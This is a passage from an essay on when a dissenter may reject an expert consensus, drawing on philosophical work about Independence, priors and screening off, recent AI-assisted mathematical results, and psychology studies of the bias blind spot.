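Personal information is of little use against a whole profession, though. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* takes up a point the philosopher Maja Spener made about disagreements between groups. If ten professors accept a claim and ten reject it, a professor on either side can vouch for her own sobriety but not for that of her nine allies. To explain the dispute this way, she would have to suppose that all ten opponents were drunk or joking and that her allies were not. A dietician who disagrees with 71% of the profession needs either a cause that could affect many people at once or something like the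 check on the $450, perhaps a large randomized trial when everyone else has relied on questionnaires. The trial would explain how the colleagues could be wrong without accusing them of bias.

### Trick questions

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, whose argument Christensen discusses, think that the explanation may sometimes use the disputed reasoning itself. In their example, a student is taking a multiple-choice mathematics test that sometimes includes decoys, which are wrong answers that look right at first. On a question about dice, the student first thinks the answer is C, then realizes that C counts the 2 twice and that the answer is A. A friend who is equally good at such tests says C. The student shouldn't lose much confidence, because the friend has probably fallen for the decoy.

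Arsenault and Irving say that the student would naturally think, "That sucker double-counted 2!" This thought depends on the student's own solution to question 8, so it violates Independence, but they consider it perfectly reasonable. They add that a student who wanted to make sure would go over the mathematics again rather than check whether C had really *seemed* like a decoy.

Arsenault and Irving don't think that people may always dismiss others in this way. On a test without trick questions, a student who answers "true" cannot use that answer to dismiss an equally good friend who answers "false". They propose that the trick question is different because the student's reasoning helps explain why the friend made the mistake. If they are right, this helps dissenters. A dietician who had nearly made the profession's mistake about chocolate, and then caught it, could use the disputed arguments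 to explain the consensus.

Christensen replies that the student has another reason, because students who think they have seen through a decoy that fooled an equally able friend are usually right. The student could have said so before reading question 8, without knowing anything about the dice. This reply also explains why the rechecking matters. Repeating the same steps may provide no new mathematical reason to prefer A, but getting the same result twice makes it more likely that the first attempt was sound.

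He also thinks we easily confuse justifying the decision to disregard someone's belief with explaining how that person went wrong. Suppose two almanacs disagree about whether more than 1.6 million people live in Barcelona, and the publisher of one pays high-school students to collect its figures from random Reddit threads. The owner of the better almanac can reject the other because of how its publisher compiled it, and then use her own to say exactly what the other got wrong about Barcelona. Similarly, once the student has an independent reason to disregard the friend's answer, it is fine to add that the friend counted the 2 twice.

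To find out which reason justified dismissing the friend, Christensen changes the test. It now contains as many double decoys as ordinary ones. A double decoy is a correct answer that looks like a decoy. In the past, when the student has rejected an apparent decoy and the friend has chosen it, the friend has been right as often as the student. Question 8 and the student's mathematical explanation about counting the 2 twice are unchanged, yet the student clearly can't dismiss the friend now. Christensen concludes that the explanation never justified the dismissal.

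A more specific explanation doesn't help either. In another of his examples, two friends' answers differ by 10, and each can point to a place where the other might have forgotten to carry a 1. If they have been right equally often in such disputes, neither may dismiss the other's answer.

The test with double decoys is not conclusive. If a wall looks red, we have a reason to believe it is red, but we lose that reason if we learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Similarly, the student's mathematical explanation could be a good reason until the student learns about double decoys. But on either view, the student must take into account how often such discoveries turn out to be right.

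For dissenters, that figure may be low. The economics student who thinks one supply-and-demand argument settles the minimum wage also feels that he has seen something the experts missed. An expert is more likely than a fellow student to know the standard mistakes, so the feeling of having avoided one is weaker evidence that the expert made it. The dietician may still say that the colleagues overlooked some flaw in the usual studies. But on Christensen's view, confidence in that explanation must rest partly on something other than the argument about the flaw, such as a record of finding flaws that colleagues later acknowledged.

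### Citing the evidence itself

Lord gives a different argument against Independence. In his example, a tenant has moved into 10 Maple Street, where letters keep arriving for a former tenant called Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, has seen only the letters and believes that Adams still lives there. The new tenant knows that only he and a roommate live there. Under Independence, the tenant may discount Priscilla's belief because he has more evidence than she does, but he may not cite that evidence. Lord imagines a referee who lets the tenant say he has more evidence, then blows a whistle when he begins to list it. Lord finds this bizarre and concludes that Independence is false.

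One could restrict Independence to people who have the same evidence, but Lord offers a counterexample. John, a philosopher, has set an exam question about the conclusion of a passage. His student Ben has read the same passage and disagrees with him about its conclusion. John may surely point to the sentences that show Ben is wrong.

A still narrower version covers only peers, who have the same evidence and regard each other as equally reliable. Lord admits that this version has no uncontroversial counterexamples, but he rejects it too. If the tenant's roommate had the same evidence and still believed that Adams lived with them, Lord thinks the tenant could disregard the roommate without wondering whether he was drunk.

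Restricting Independence to peers would also make it useless for arguing that dissenters need an error theory. If Ben says that John must be wrong because Ben's own reading is different, he is being dogmatic, but a rule about peers doesn't forbid this, since John is the better judge. A rule could cover both peers and superiors, though Lord objects that it would still permit dogmatism towards people who know less. That is a fair criticism of a general theory of dogmatism, but the argument for requiring error theories only needs a rule that applies to experts.

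Christensen answers Lord with a case about two weather forecasters who have the same data and equally good records. One predicts rain and the other, Wendy, does not. If the tenant could dismiss Priscilla simply by citing his evidence for his view, the first forecaster could dismiss Wendy by citing the data for rain. He clearly can't, even if he has read the data correctly. Christensen adds that if Independence were false, it should be easy to find cases where it gives the wrong verdict about whether to stand firm. Lord doesn't claim that Priscilla's case is one of these. He accepts that Independence allows the tenant to discount her belief, but objects that it gives the wrong reason for doing so.

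In Priscilla's and Ben's cases, the person who stands firm has more evidence or more skill than the opponent. Someone who disagrees with most of a profession usually has less evidence or less skill than its members, so even if Lord is right about these two cases, they do little to show that dissenters are exempt from the demand.

### Attempts at a precise rule

It is hard to say exactly what a person must set aside. Suppose the diner knows that his friend is bad at arithmetic when the bill contains 7s, and tonight's bill contains three 7s. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, says the diner should take this into account. A rule that made him ignore the figures on the bill would therefore be too strict. He needs to set aside the support the figures give to $43, but not the figures themselves.

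Andrew Moon presents further counterexamples in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In one that Christensen adapts, Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Boris knows nothing else about Quinn, who then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris can apparently dismiss Quinn's claim by relying on the belief that Quinn disputes. Moon proposes a version of Independence with exceptions for such cases. Christensen thinks the exceptions are unnecessary, because Boris can rely instead on the fact that a source he knows to be reliable told him both things.

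Christensen's own approach treats a person's conclusion like an instrument reading. Alicia is 99% sure of a conclusion about some birthdays that she has correctly deduced from what a reliable source told her. She then learns that someone has given her a drug that makes 30% of such conclusions wrong, even when the person feels clear-headed. Setting aside her deduction, she should ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone on this drug reached it with high confidence. The answer is about 70%, and her confidence should reflect that. The dietician can similarly ask how often people with this training are right when they are highly confident of a claim that most of their colleagues reject.

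This approach also avoids having to list all the relevant evidence, which would be hopeless in a dispute about what killed the dinosaurs. But it is hard to apply to people whose judgment of their own reliability is also suspect. Isaac believes that his country's president is a habitual liar, and many of his compatriots disagree. He knows that his loathing for the man may distort his judgment. He might ask whether rhetoric or racism has misled his compatriots, but his loathing could distort that answer too. He would then have to assess how well he assesses his own reliability, and Christensen isn't sure where this would stop. Christensen says he has no "clear, clean, and precise" way of meeting all the difficulties, but he still thinks some such principle is necessary, because it would be irrational for a pilot who may be short of oxygen to trust her fuel calculation just because it seems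 right to her.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of beliefs

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson reaches a related conclusion without using Independence. He considers people who follow Bayes's rule and have the same evidence but still disagree. They must have different priors, the probabilities they start with before considering any evidence. Hanson asks what such people can consistently believe about where those priors came from.

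He imagines an earlier stage at which nobody yet knows which priors people will receive. A person's probabilities at this stage are their pre-prior. Hanson's pre-rationality condition says that if we take person *i*'s pre-prior and add the information about who received which prior, we should get *i*'s actual prior. In symbols, for any event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

where qᵢ is the person's pre-prior and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone receives.

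In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data, but one favors an open (infinite) universe and the other a closed (finite) one. Call them Ann and Bob, and suppose that Ann's prior for an open universe is 80% and Bob's is 30%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both also think that their priors were equally likely to have been swapped, with Ann at 30% and Bob at 80%, and that no other assignment was possible.

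By the condition, Ann's pre-prior must make an open universe 80% likely given the actual assignment and 30% likely given the reverse. Before she knows the assignment, her probability is the average, 55%. If nature had assigned the priors by tossing a coin that had no connection with the universe, learning the result would have left her at 55%. Since it moves her to 80%, she must think that the assignment is evidence about the universe. Bayes's rule gives the chance of the actual assignment if the universe is open as 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55, or 73%. If the universe is closed, it is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.45, or 22%. The same calculation for Bob gives almost the opposite figures:

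| | Chance of the actual assignment if the universe is open | Chance if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| According to Ann | 73% | 22% |
| According to Bob | 27% | 78% |

Ann is committed to thinking that her prior was likely to favor an open universe if the universe was open. Bob is committed to thinking that his prior follows the truth and hers doesn't. So they disagree about where their priors came from as well as about the universe. If they agreed that the assignment of their priors had nothing to do with the universe, the condition would require them to have the same prior for an open universe.

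Hanson argues that ordinary views about the origins of beliefs don't support this kind of favoritism. If a gene made people optimistic, a woman would be no more likely than her sister to inherit it when optimism was justified. He gives a cruder example in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on Overcoming Bias. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back.

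If a dissenter has the same evidence as the experts, the theorem supports something close to the demand for an error theory. The dissenter must believe that whatever produced their own starting assumptions is a better guide to the truth than whatever produced the experts'. But the experts must believe the same about themselves, and the theorem doesn't favor the larger group. The theorem also doesn't apply to disagreements that result from different evidence or mistakes in reasoning, which probably include most real disputes with experts.

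The condition itself is open to doubt. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes it as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and finds it interesting but "not clearly right". Someone might reasonably say that a medieval upbringing would have given them bad starting assumptions about witches, and so made them wrong. A pre-rational person can't say this, because if the medieval assumptions put the chance of witches at 90%, that person would have to think that, given such an upbringing, there really was a 90% chance of witches.

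Someone who accepts the condition can satisfy it in more than one way. Ann could move her prior towards Bob's, or she could decide that her own had unusually good origins. Hanson uses genetics and psychology to argue that the second choice is implausible. How far the origins of a belief can discredit it is a further question.

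## Can a good argument justify dissent by itself?

Some dissenters have only what they think is a good argument on the disputed question, with no theory about what produced the experts' opinion and no evidence of bias. Independence would stop them from using that argument to dismiss the experts' opinion. But a good enough argument might make the opinion irrelevant, so they wouldn't have to dismiss it.

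### When an argument makes authority redundant

In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks. Their listener, Arthur, thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely and the boy's 10%. Then both present full technical cases. The cases are equally good, the references check out, and Arthur knows enough to follow the arguments. Yudkowsky thinks the geologist now has at best a minor advantage, because his fame was a clue to the quality of his arguments, which Arthur has now heard.

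In probability theory, fact A *screens off* fact B if B adds no information once we know A. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery, and otherwise it is dry. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

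Expert opinion has a similar chain behind it. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who come across those arguments tend to believe it. When we hear only that an expert believes the claim, we infer that good arguments probably exist, and from them that the claim is probably true. When we know the arguments themselves, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument).

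This equation holds only for someone who has the whole argument, including any evidence against it, and can judge every step. Yudkowsky admits that in practice nobody can do entirely without authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. One reader commented that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky himself commented that readers should not apply his advice to global warming, because it involves so many different observations that checking them oneself is even more hopeless than choosing an authority.

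Arthur also can judge an argument only by his own reading of it, which can be wrong, just as an expert's can. The experts' opinion therefore matters unless his reading is almost certain to be right. Suppose that 90% of the arguments that seem flawless to a dissenter are flawless. Suppose also that experts who study an argument reject 5% of the flawless ones and 95% of the flawed ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the dissenter's. The dissenter starts with odds of 9:1 that the argument is flawless. When the experts reject it, the odds fall to 9:19, a probability of 32%. If the dissenter misjudged only one such argument in a million, the odds after the same rejection would still be over 50,000:1.

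### When a judgment makes evidence redundant

The opposite claim is that once we know someone's judgment, the evidence behind it adds nothing. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, compares this to a detective looking for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints matter because they show that the suspect was there, so they add nothing to the case against her if the detective already knows she was there during the crime. Likewise, evidence might support a conclusion only because it leads a rational person to a judgment, which in turn supports the conclusion. Counting both the evidence and the judgment would then count the same thing twice.

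For an outsider who cannot assess the evidence, this is roughly right. Lewis imagines Oliver, who knows nothing about a certain tree except that two equally good judges disagree about how likely it is to be an oak. Oliver can do no better than average their figures, and Lewis thinks the judges should do the same. Each judge's probability already reflects everything that judge noticed about the tree, so a judge who averages the two figures and then adjusts the result for the shape of the leaves counts the leaves twice.

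Weatherson denies that judges stand in the same relation to their own judgments as Oliver does. A judge has the evidence as well as the judgment she based on it. If an equally able colleague disagrees, their two judgments may cancel out, but she still has the evidence to break the tie. He argues that judgments do not screen off evidence, and that philosophers must assume they do if they want equally able people to give each other's views equal weight.

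One of Weatherson's counterexamples is Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift. In the story, doctors at that stage are typically too cautious. Helen happens to be immune to this, but she has no reason to think so. Her patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, but there is a realistic chance that it would do harm, and further tests would settle the matter. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she should reason that her "probably" is likely too cautious and prescribe the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice".

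The example is weaker than it looks. Weatherson also says that an exhausted doctor should double-check a prescription because a doctor's duty of care can require more than a well-supported belief. The same duty could require Helen to run the tests even if she ought to be more confident.

His other objection is harder to answer. If a judgment replaces the evidence, the person now has new evidence, namely the judgment, and will form a further judgment on that basis. This further judgment replaces the earlier one, and so on, until the person has no evidence left. One way to stop the regress is to allow only judgments that people would still endorse after learning that they had made them. Weatherson tests this on a slightly overconfident baseball fan, who knows that when he gives a result a probability of *x*, the rational figure is

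y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

If he thinks the home team is 75% likely to win, he should correct this to 73%. But he should then correct 73% to 71%, and so on until he reaches 50%. The only other figures that need no correction are 0 and 100%. Yet if the home team is much stronger, and stronger teams usually but not always win, his probability should plainly be high but below 100%.

Even if Weatherson is right, dissenters still have reason to consider what the experts think. He allows that someone who disagrees with an equal may need to hold their view more tentatively. Most dissenters can follow the evidence but sometimes misread it, so both the evidence and other people's judgments are useful to them.

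### Standing firm because one is right

If evidence can break a tie, someone who has read it correctly is better placed than someone who has not. Kelly (2006) uses this in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* to defend the right-reasons view, that whoever reasoned correctly may stand firm. Suppose two equally able people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Kelly argues that if one of them has misjudged the evidence, their positions are not symmetrical, and the other's preference for their own conclusion is not as arbitrary as it seems. That person can think the first is mistaken without claiming to be the better judge in general, just as a chess player can beat an opponent of equal skill.

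Kelly also argues that the number of people on each side can be an accident. He imagines a tyrant who kills everyone who accepts one of the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers. The survivors' agreement would be no evidence for their answer. He then imagines a world without the tyrant, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to find the same side's arguments convincing. A student there has the same arguments as a student here, and Kelly doubts that the two should reach different conclusions. But he has to stipulate that the agreement is a coincidence. When nearly everyone who studies a real question is convinced by the same argument, one likely explanation is that the argument is good.

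Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends the right-reasons view with a more formal argument. In his example, Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic, work on a problem whose details entail its answer. Greg gets it right and Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum thinks Greg would be irrational to give up his answer when he learns of Ben's.

His argument starts from a principle that most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. He then supposes, for the sake of contradiction, that a woman's evidence requires a certain belief, but that misleading testimony makes it rational for her to think that rationality forbids it.

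1. If she keeps the belief, she holds something that she thinks rationality forbids, which violates the principle.
2. If she drops it, she lacks a belief that her evidence requires.
3. Either way she is irrational, so the testimony cannot have made it rational for her to think the belief forbidden.

Titelbaum extends this result to mistakes about what rationality requires in other situations, including the person's own situation at an earlier time.

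Suppose a thousand people who are much better at arithmetic than Greg tell him that the details of the problem entail a different answer. Titelbaum concludes from the extended result that Greg should not believe them, because he would then have a false belief about what his original evidence required. Titelbaum admits that this "feels preposterous". Kelly himself later used this kind of case against the right-reasons view, and adopted a compromise in which the original evidence and the opinions both count. Titelbaum keeps his principle, but suggests that the experts might make Greg's belief less well justified without making it irrational. He also considers whether Greg faces a dilemma in which every option is irrational in some way.

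Ben presumably feels just as sure as Greg does, so how can Greg know that he is the one who reasoned correctly? Titelbaum replies that a rule for people who have reasoned correctly need not help them find out whether they have. He compares it to the rule that people who ought to do something also ought to take the necessary steps. Nobody rejects that rule just because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. If Ben misapplies the right-reasons view, his arithmetic is at fault. Greg can see that the details entail his answer as easily after hearing from Ben as before.

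This is a fair defense of a theory of rationality, but it is little help to a dietician deciding whether to trust an argument that most of the profession rejects. On the right-reasons view, she should keep her conclusion if she has read the evidence correctly, but she is trying to find out whether she has. An onlooker who cannot assess the evidence could not apply the view.

### Demoting experts because of how they reason

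The researcher John Halstead argues that bad reasoning on a question can be enough to stop treating someone as an expert on it, even without an independent account of what biased them. Suppose you consider Geoff and Hilda equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. If you learn that Geoff relies on homeopathy in other areas of medicine, even a defender of epistemic modesty will let you trust him less. But if Geoff gives homeopathic arguments about the sleeping pills themselves, you may not trust him less for it under a strict version of modesty, because you would be judging him on the disputed question. Halstead sees no reason for this difference, since bad reasoning about sleeping pills is surely evidence of how well someone judges them.

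Halstead denies that this favors your own opinion merely because it is yours. He argues that your reason for demoting Geoff is that his reasoning is bad, not that you believe it is bad. If you imagine a case where you believe Geoff's reasoning is bad but are wrong, you will agree that you should not demote him there. Halstead admits that an opponent of free trade could use the same method to dismiss every trade economist, but he blames the opponent's poor reasoning, not the method.

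In an exchange with Halstead, Lewis rejected this kind of demotion. He described a crackpot who decides that there are no more real numbers than natural numbers, and concludes from the disagreement that all mathematicians are fools. Lewis expected people who demote experts for disagreeing with them to do much worse than people who lose some confidence in their own reasons for disagreeing. Those who demote experts also become entrenched, because they can dismiss each new opponent in the same way.

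Suppose someone denies an obvious truth, such as "if a, then a". Halstead asked why this mistake shouldn't count against them on that question, since it would clearly count against them on the next one. Lewis answered that a great many other people tacitly agree with us about obvious truths, so the person is disagreeing with them too.

Geoff is in the same position, since medical scientists overwhelmingly reject homeopathy. We can demote him without relying on our own opinion about sleeping pills, so his case doesn't show that one person may demote a whole profession. The crackpot could also repeat Halstead's answer about reasons, saying that he demotes mathematicians because their reasoning is bad and that he shouldn't if it were good.

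Another of Halstead's examples is more useful to dissenters. In a review of whether saving lives affects fertility, David Roodman ruled out comparisons between countries and gave more weight to studies with certain other designs. Halstead counts this as using object-level reasons to decide which experts to follow. A dissenter can often make such choices before knowing which answer the better studies support, which makes it harder to bias the choices towards a favored conclusion.

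### Arguments the experts have already heard

An argument is an especially weak reason to reject a consensus when the experts already know it. Lewis calls such arguments "silver bullets", and his main example is an economics student's case against the minimum wage. The economists' opinions depend on that argument and on others the student hasn't met, so they still give evidence to a student who knows the argument. Many economists favor a minimum wage despite the argument, which is evidence that it has a flaw or that something outweighs it. The student should take this evidence seriously even if the flaw is hard to find.

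If the experts have not heard an argument, their opinions cannot reflect it. But Lewis warns that most people who think they have such an argument are mistaken. The experts may already know it and consider it too weak to discuss, or they may have discussed it in papers the dissenter missed. He suggests that dissenters predict what the experts would think after hearing the argument, adjust somewhat for their fondness for their own ideas, and adopt the resulting opinion now. They can then test the prediction by making the argument public. If the experts hardly change their minds, the dissenter should think less of the argument. This works only if the experts listen and judge fairly, which dissenters with an error theory often deny.

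### Beliefs too secure to give up

A dissenter who cannot answer the experts might still give the Moorean reply that the disputed belief is better supported than at least one premise of any argument against it. Frances grants that this can be reasonable if the comparison is true and well supported. If someone offered him a purely philosophical argument that he has no brain, he would know it was unsound even if he never found the mistake. He also counts the beliefs that twice two is four and that there are trees in North America as secure enough. A belief in angels is much less secure, although it may have been reasonable before the believer learned how few specialists share it.

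The Moorean way has the merit of protecting people from clever arguments they cannot answer, without requiring an error theory. But when Frances dismisses the argument about his brain, nearly everyone, including the experts, agrees with him. It would be very strange for four out of five specialists to reject a belief as secure as "twice two is four".

Klier also rejects the Moorean way, because two arguments with contradictory conclusions cannot both be sound. That misses the point, because someone who responds in the Moorean way does not grant that the opposing argument is sound. Klier proposes instead that people with relevant expertise should go by the argument. He reasons that an argument is the best means of deciding whether something is true, and that the best means matters more than any consensus. He adds that Frances calls attempts to explain away a consensus only *usually* irrational,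 so some must be rational, and he concludes that experts can disregard a consensus.

This doesn't help a dissenter much. Even if one such explanation in twenty is rational, a dietician needs a reason to think that hers is the one. Arguments may be the best route to the truth, but anyone who relies on an argument is relying on their own reading of it, and the consensus consists of many other trained people's readings, often of the same argument. Klier's advice makes good sense for a profession as a whole, which would learn nothing if its members only counted each other's opinions. It is less useful to a member who has studied the argument and finds that most of her colleagues have too, and disagree with her.

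### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, an argument can be enough to justify dissent. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. One such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions, is 1 everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which takes (u, v) back to (u − v², v).

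Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a polynomial map can be reversed near every point if its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He announced it in a casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. To check the counterexample, one confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant and finds two different inputs that give the same output, which is impossible for an invertible map. Tao noted that the check is extremely quick. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, written by a teacher,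 includes short code for it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They report that other checks, including one in the program Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement.

People could accept the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without explaining why mathematicians had missed it, or even knowing why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the polynomials, but say the coefficients are still unexplained. Relying on past opinion, however, gave the wrong answer when Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample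 existed and that the problem was still open.

A result about matrix multiplication contradicted a more definite expectation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Over several decades, researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that the lowest value is 9/4.

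According to Maier, OpenAI had already published a method with that exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. But a still faster method could have existed, so an exponent of 2 remained possible. The November proof ruled this out by showing that no method can do better. A reader can't check a claim about every possible method by trying a few numbers, but the proof includes a formal version of the exponent result in Lean, so a computer can check the steps. As with the Jacobian conjecture, the proof doesn't depend on explaining why so many people expected something else.

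In both cases the experts also knew they had no proof. They were predicting the answer to an open question, so their view was easier to give up than a belief they thought they had established.

### From proofs to evidence and forecasts

A proof puts a dissenter in a strong position partly because it is complete. Once someone has a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, no further fact about polynomials can make the conjecture true. Evidence about chocolate is never complete in this way. A study that looks decisive may have a flaw that only another study reveals, and the experts are more likely to know about that other study. So someone who has learned one argument in such a dispute still has reason to take the experts' opinion into account.

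Checking a proof can also be far more reliable than judging ordinary evidence. Calculating a determinant requires almost no judgment, so a careful dissenter with a computer may be close to the one-in-a-million error rate in the earlier example. Deciding whether a survey of chocolate eaters has properly allowed for poverty is more like the case with one error in ten, or worse. Experts can also do a quick check at once, so Lewis's test of making the argument public may give a result within a day. A dietician could wait years for colleagues to repeat a trial, and until they do, she may not know whether they have found her argument weak or have not looked at it.

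Some steps in an empirical dispute do resemble a proof. The dietician might discover an addition error in the profession's most important study. Anyone could repeat the sum, so she could say that the study was wrong without explaining how its authors and reviewers had missed the mistake. But this would only remove a reason to think chocolate harmless. To conclude that chocolate causes schizophrenia, she would need more evidence, and weighing that evidence would again take judgment.

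Forecasts are even less like proofs. A prediction about a war or a new technology depends on which past cases are similar enough to count, how much weight each consideration deserves, and whether anyone has overlooked something important. A forecaster who writes down every step may still be unable to show that the list of considerations is complete. Before the event, other people can check only parts of the forecast, such as its arithmetic or its near-term predictions. If those predictions keep coming true while the experts' predictions fail, the dissenter has evidence of being the better forecaster, but not proof that the main forecast is right.

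## Why are explanations of other people's errors so easy to invent?

When a dispute is too hard to settle by argument, as most disputes over forecasts are, a dissenter can still offer an explanation for the experts' view, which usually takes much less work. *When the Public is Justified in Ignoring the Expert Consensus*, an essay on the website infidels.org, says in one sentence that New Testament scholars believe Jesus existed because many of them are committed Christians. This may be partly true, but the essay doesn't make the obvious check of comparing Christian scholars with others. Bart Ehrman, for example, is an agnostic New Testament scholar who wrote a book arguing that Jesus existed.

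### The bias blind spot

People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave Stanford undergraduates short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how much they showed each bias and how much the average American did. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) report in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that the students considered themselves less susceptible to all eight. Students comparing themselves with classmates gave similar answers, as did travelers at San Francisco airport comparing themselves with other travelers.

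In another of the 2002 studies, pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, whatever their real performance. Those told they had done well tended to call the test valid, and those told they had done badly tended to call it invalid. The researchers then described the self-serving bias and asked whether it might have affected either person's opinion of the test. Participants were more likely to see the bias in their partner's opinion than in their own.

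Vanity probably explains some of this, but the participants readily admitted to other faults, such as procrastinating. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross think that introspection also misleads people. Someone who wonders whether they are biased looks for a biased motive in their own thoughts, and usually finds none, because most biases work unconsciously. They judge other people by general ideas about how people behave. A dietician who examines her own motives may find only concern for her patients, but suspect her colleagues of bias because of who pays for their conferences.

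Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the 2002 studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people and found the blind spot again. They also confirmed that people see a larger gap between themselves and others for biases than for ordinary shortcomings.

In two experiments with 1,057 people, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*) found that participants rated themselves as less susceptible to bias than the average respondent. In the first experiment, they rated the average respondent at 4.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, and themselves at 4.20. The meaning of this gap is less certain, because Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from the wording of the questions. A typical description of a bias begins with the statement that psychologists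 have found it in people. Participants who believe this have a good reason to attribute the bias to the average person, but they have learned nothing about themselves in particular.

If this is right, ratings of the average person should cluster above the middle of the scale, while self-ratings should vary more, and both experiments showed this pattern. In the first, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint, but only 50% rated themselves above it. Mandel and colleagues also found less support for the introspection account than earlier studies had. Their participants said they relied more on general ideas about behavior than on introspection, even when judging themselves.

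The wording may well explain part of the gap, though Mandel and colleagues didn't test this directly by varying the wording. Their results also give clever dissenters no reason to think they are exempt, since people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, and this was not because they were less biased.

### More disagreement, more perceived bias

People see more bias in those who disagree with them, and the wording of the questions can't easily explain this. In a study that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe, Stanford students gave their views on ten subjects, including abortion and Hillary Clinton. Each then read another student's anonymous answers and rated how much good reasons and biases had shaped both sets of views. The more the two disagreed, the less favorably students rated the balance of good reasons to biases in the other person's views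 (a correlation of −0.47). This was mostly because they saw fewer good reasons (−0.58). They also tended to see more bias, but that correlation was weaker (0.18).

In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2006) attributes this pattern partly to naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it really is. People who assume this expect any reasonable person with the same facts to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they first wonder whether that person lacks information. If not, they conclude that the person is biased. Experts are especially likely to be judged biased in this way, because it is hard to believe that they haven't heard the facts.

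Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes an experiment from Kennedy and Pronin's *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008) in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect.

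Other participants planned how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. If a psychological profile portrayed him as prone to bias, they were more inclined to attack his credibility and less inclined to listen to him. Participants also thought aggressive opponents were more biased than cooperative ones. Kennedy and Pronin call the result a conflict spiral. A dietician who accuses her colleagues of taking money from candy companies will probably get angry replies, which she may then take as further evidence of bias.

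A larger study, conducted just before the first presidential debate of 2016, found the same tendency among voters. In *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) asked 870 Americans what influenced the average Trump supporter and the average Clinton supporter. Participants rated good influences, such as knowledge of the facts, and bad ones, such as propaganda, from 1 to 7. Partisans rated the good influences 1.24 points higher than the bad ones for their own side, but 3 points lower than the bad ones for the other side. Undecided voters rated the bad influences higher than the good ones for both sides.

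Some of the people whom participants in these studies considered biased surely were biased. But people on both sides of a dispute think their opponents are biased, so a dissenter's impression that the experts are biased is weak evidence that they are.

### Why accusations persuade

A dissenter who does come up with such an explanation will often find people willing to believe it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 college students a series of unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. For some claims, the students also read a sentence attacking either the evidence or the scientist. They might read that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the powder's manufacturer for over eight years.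 The students rated each claim on a six-point scale. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 199 adults from across the United States.

| Criticism | Average fall in support, students | Average fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
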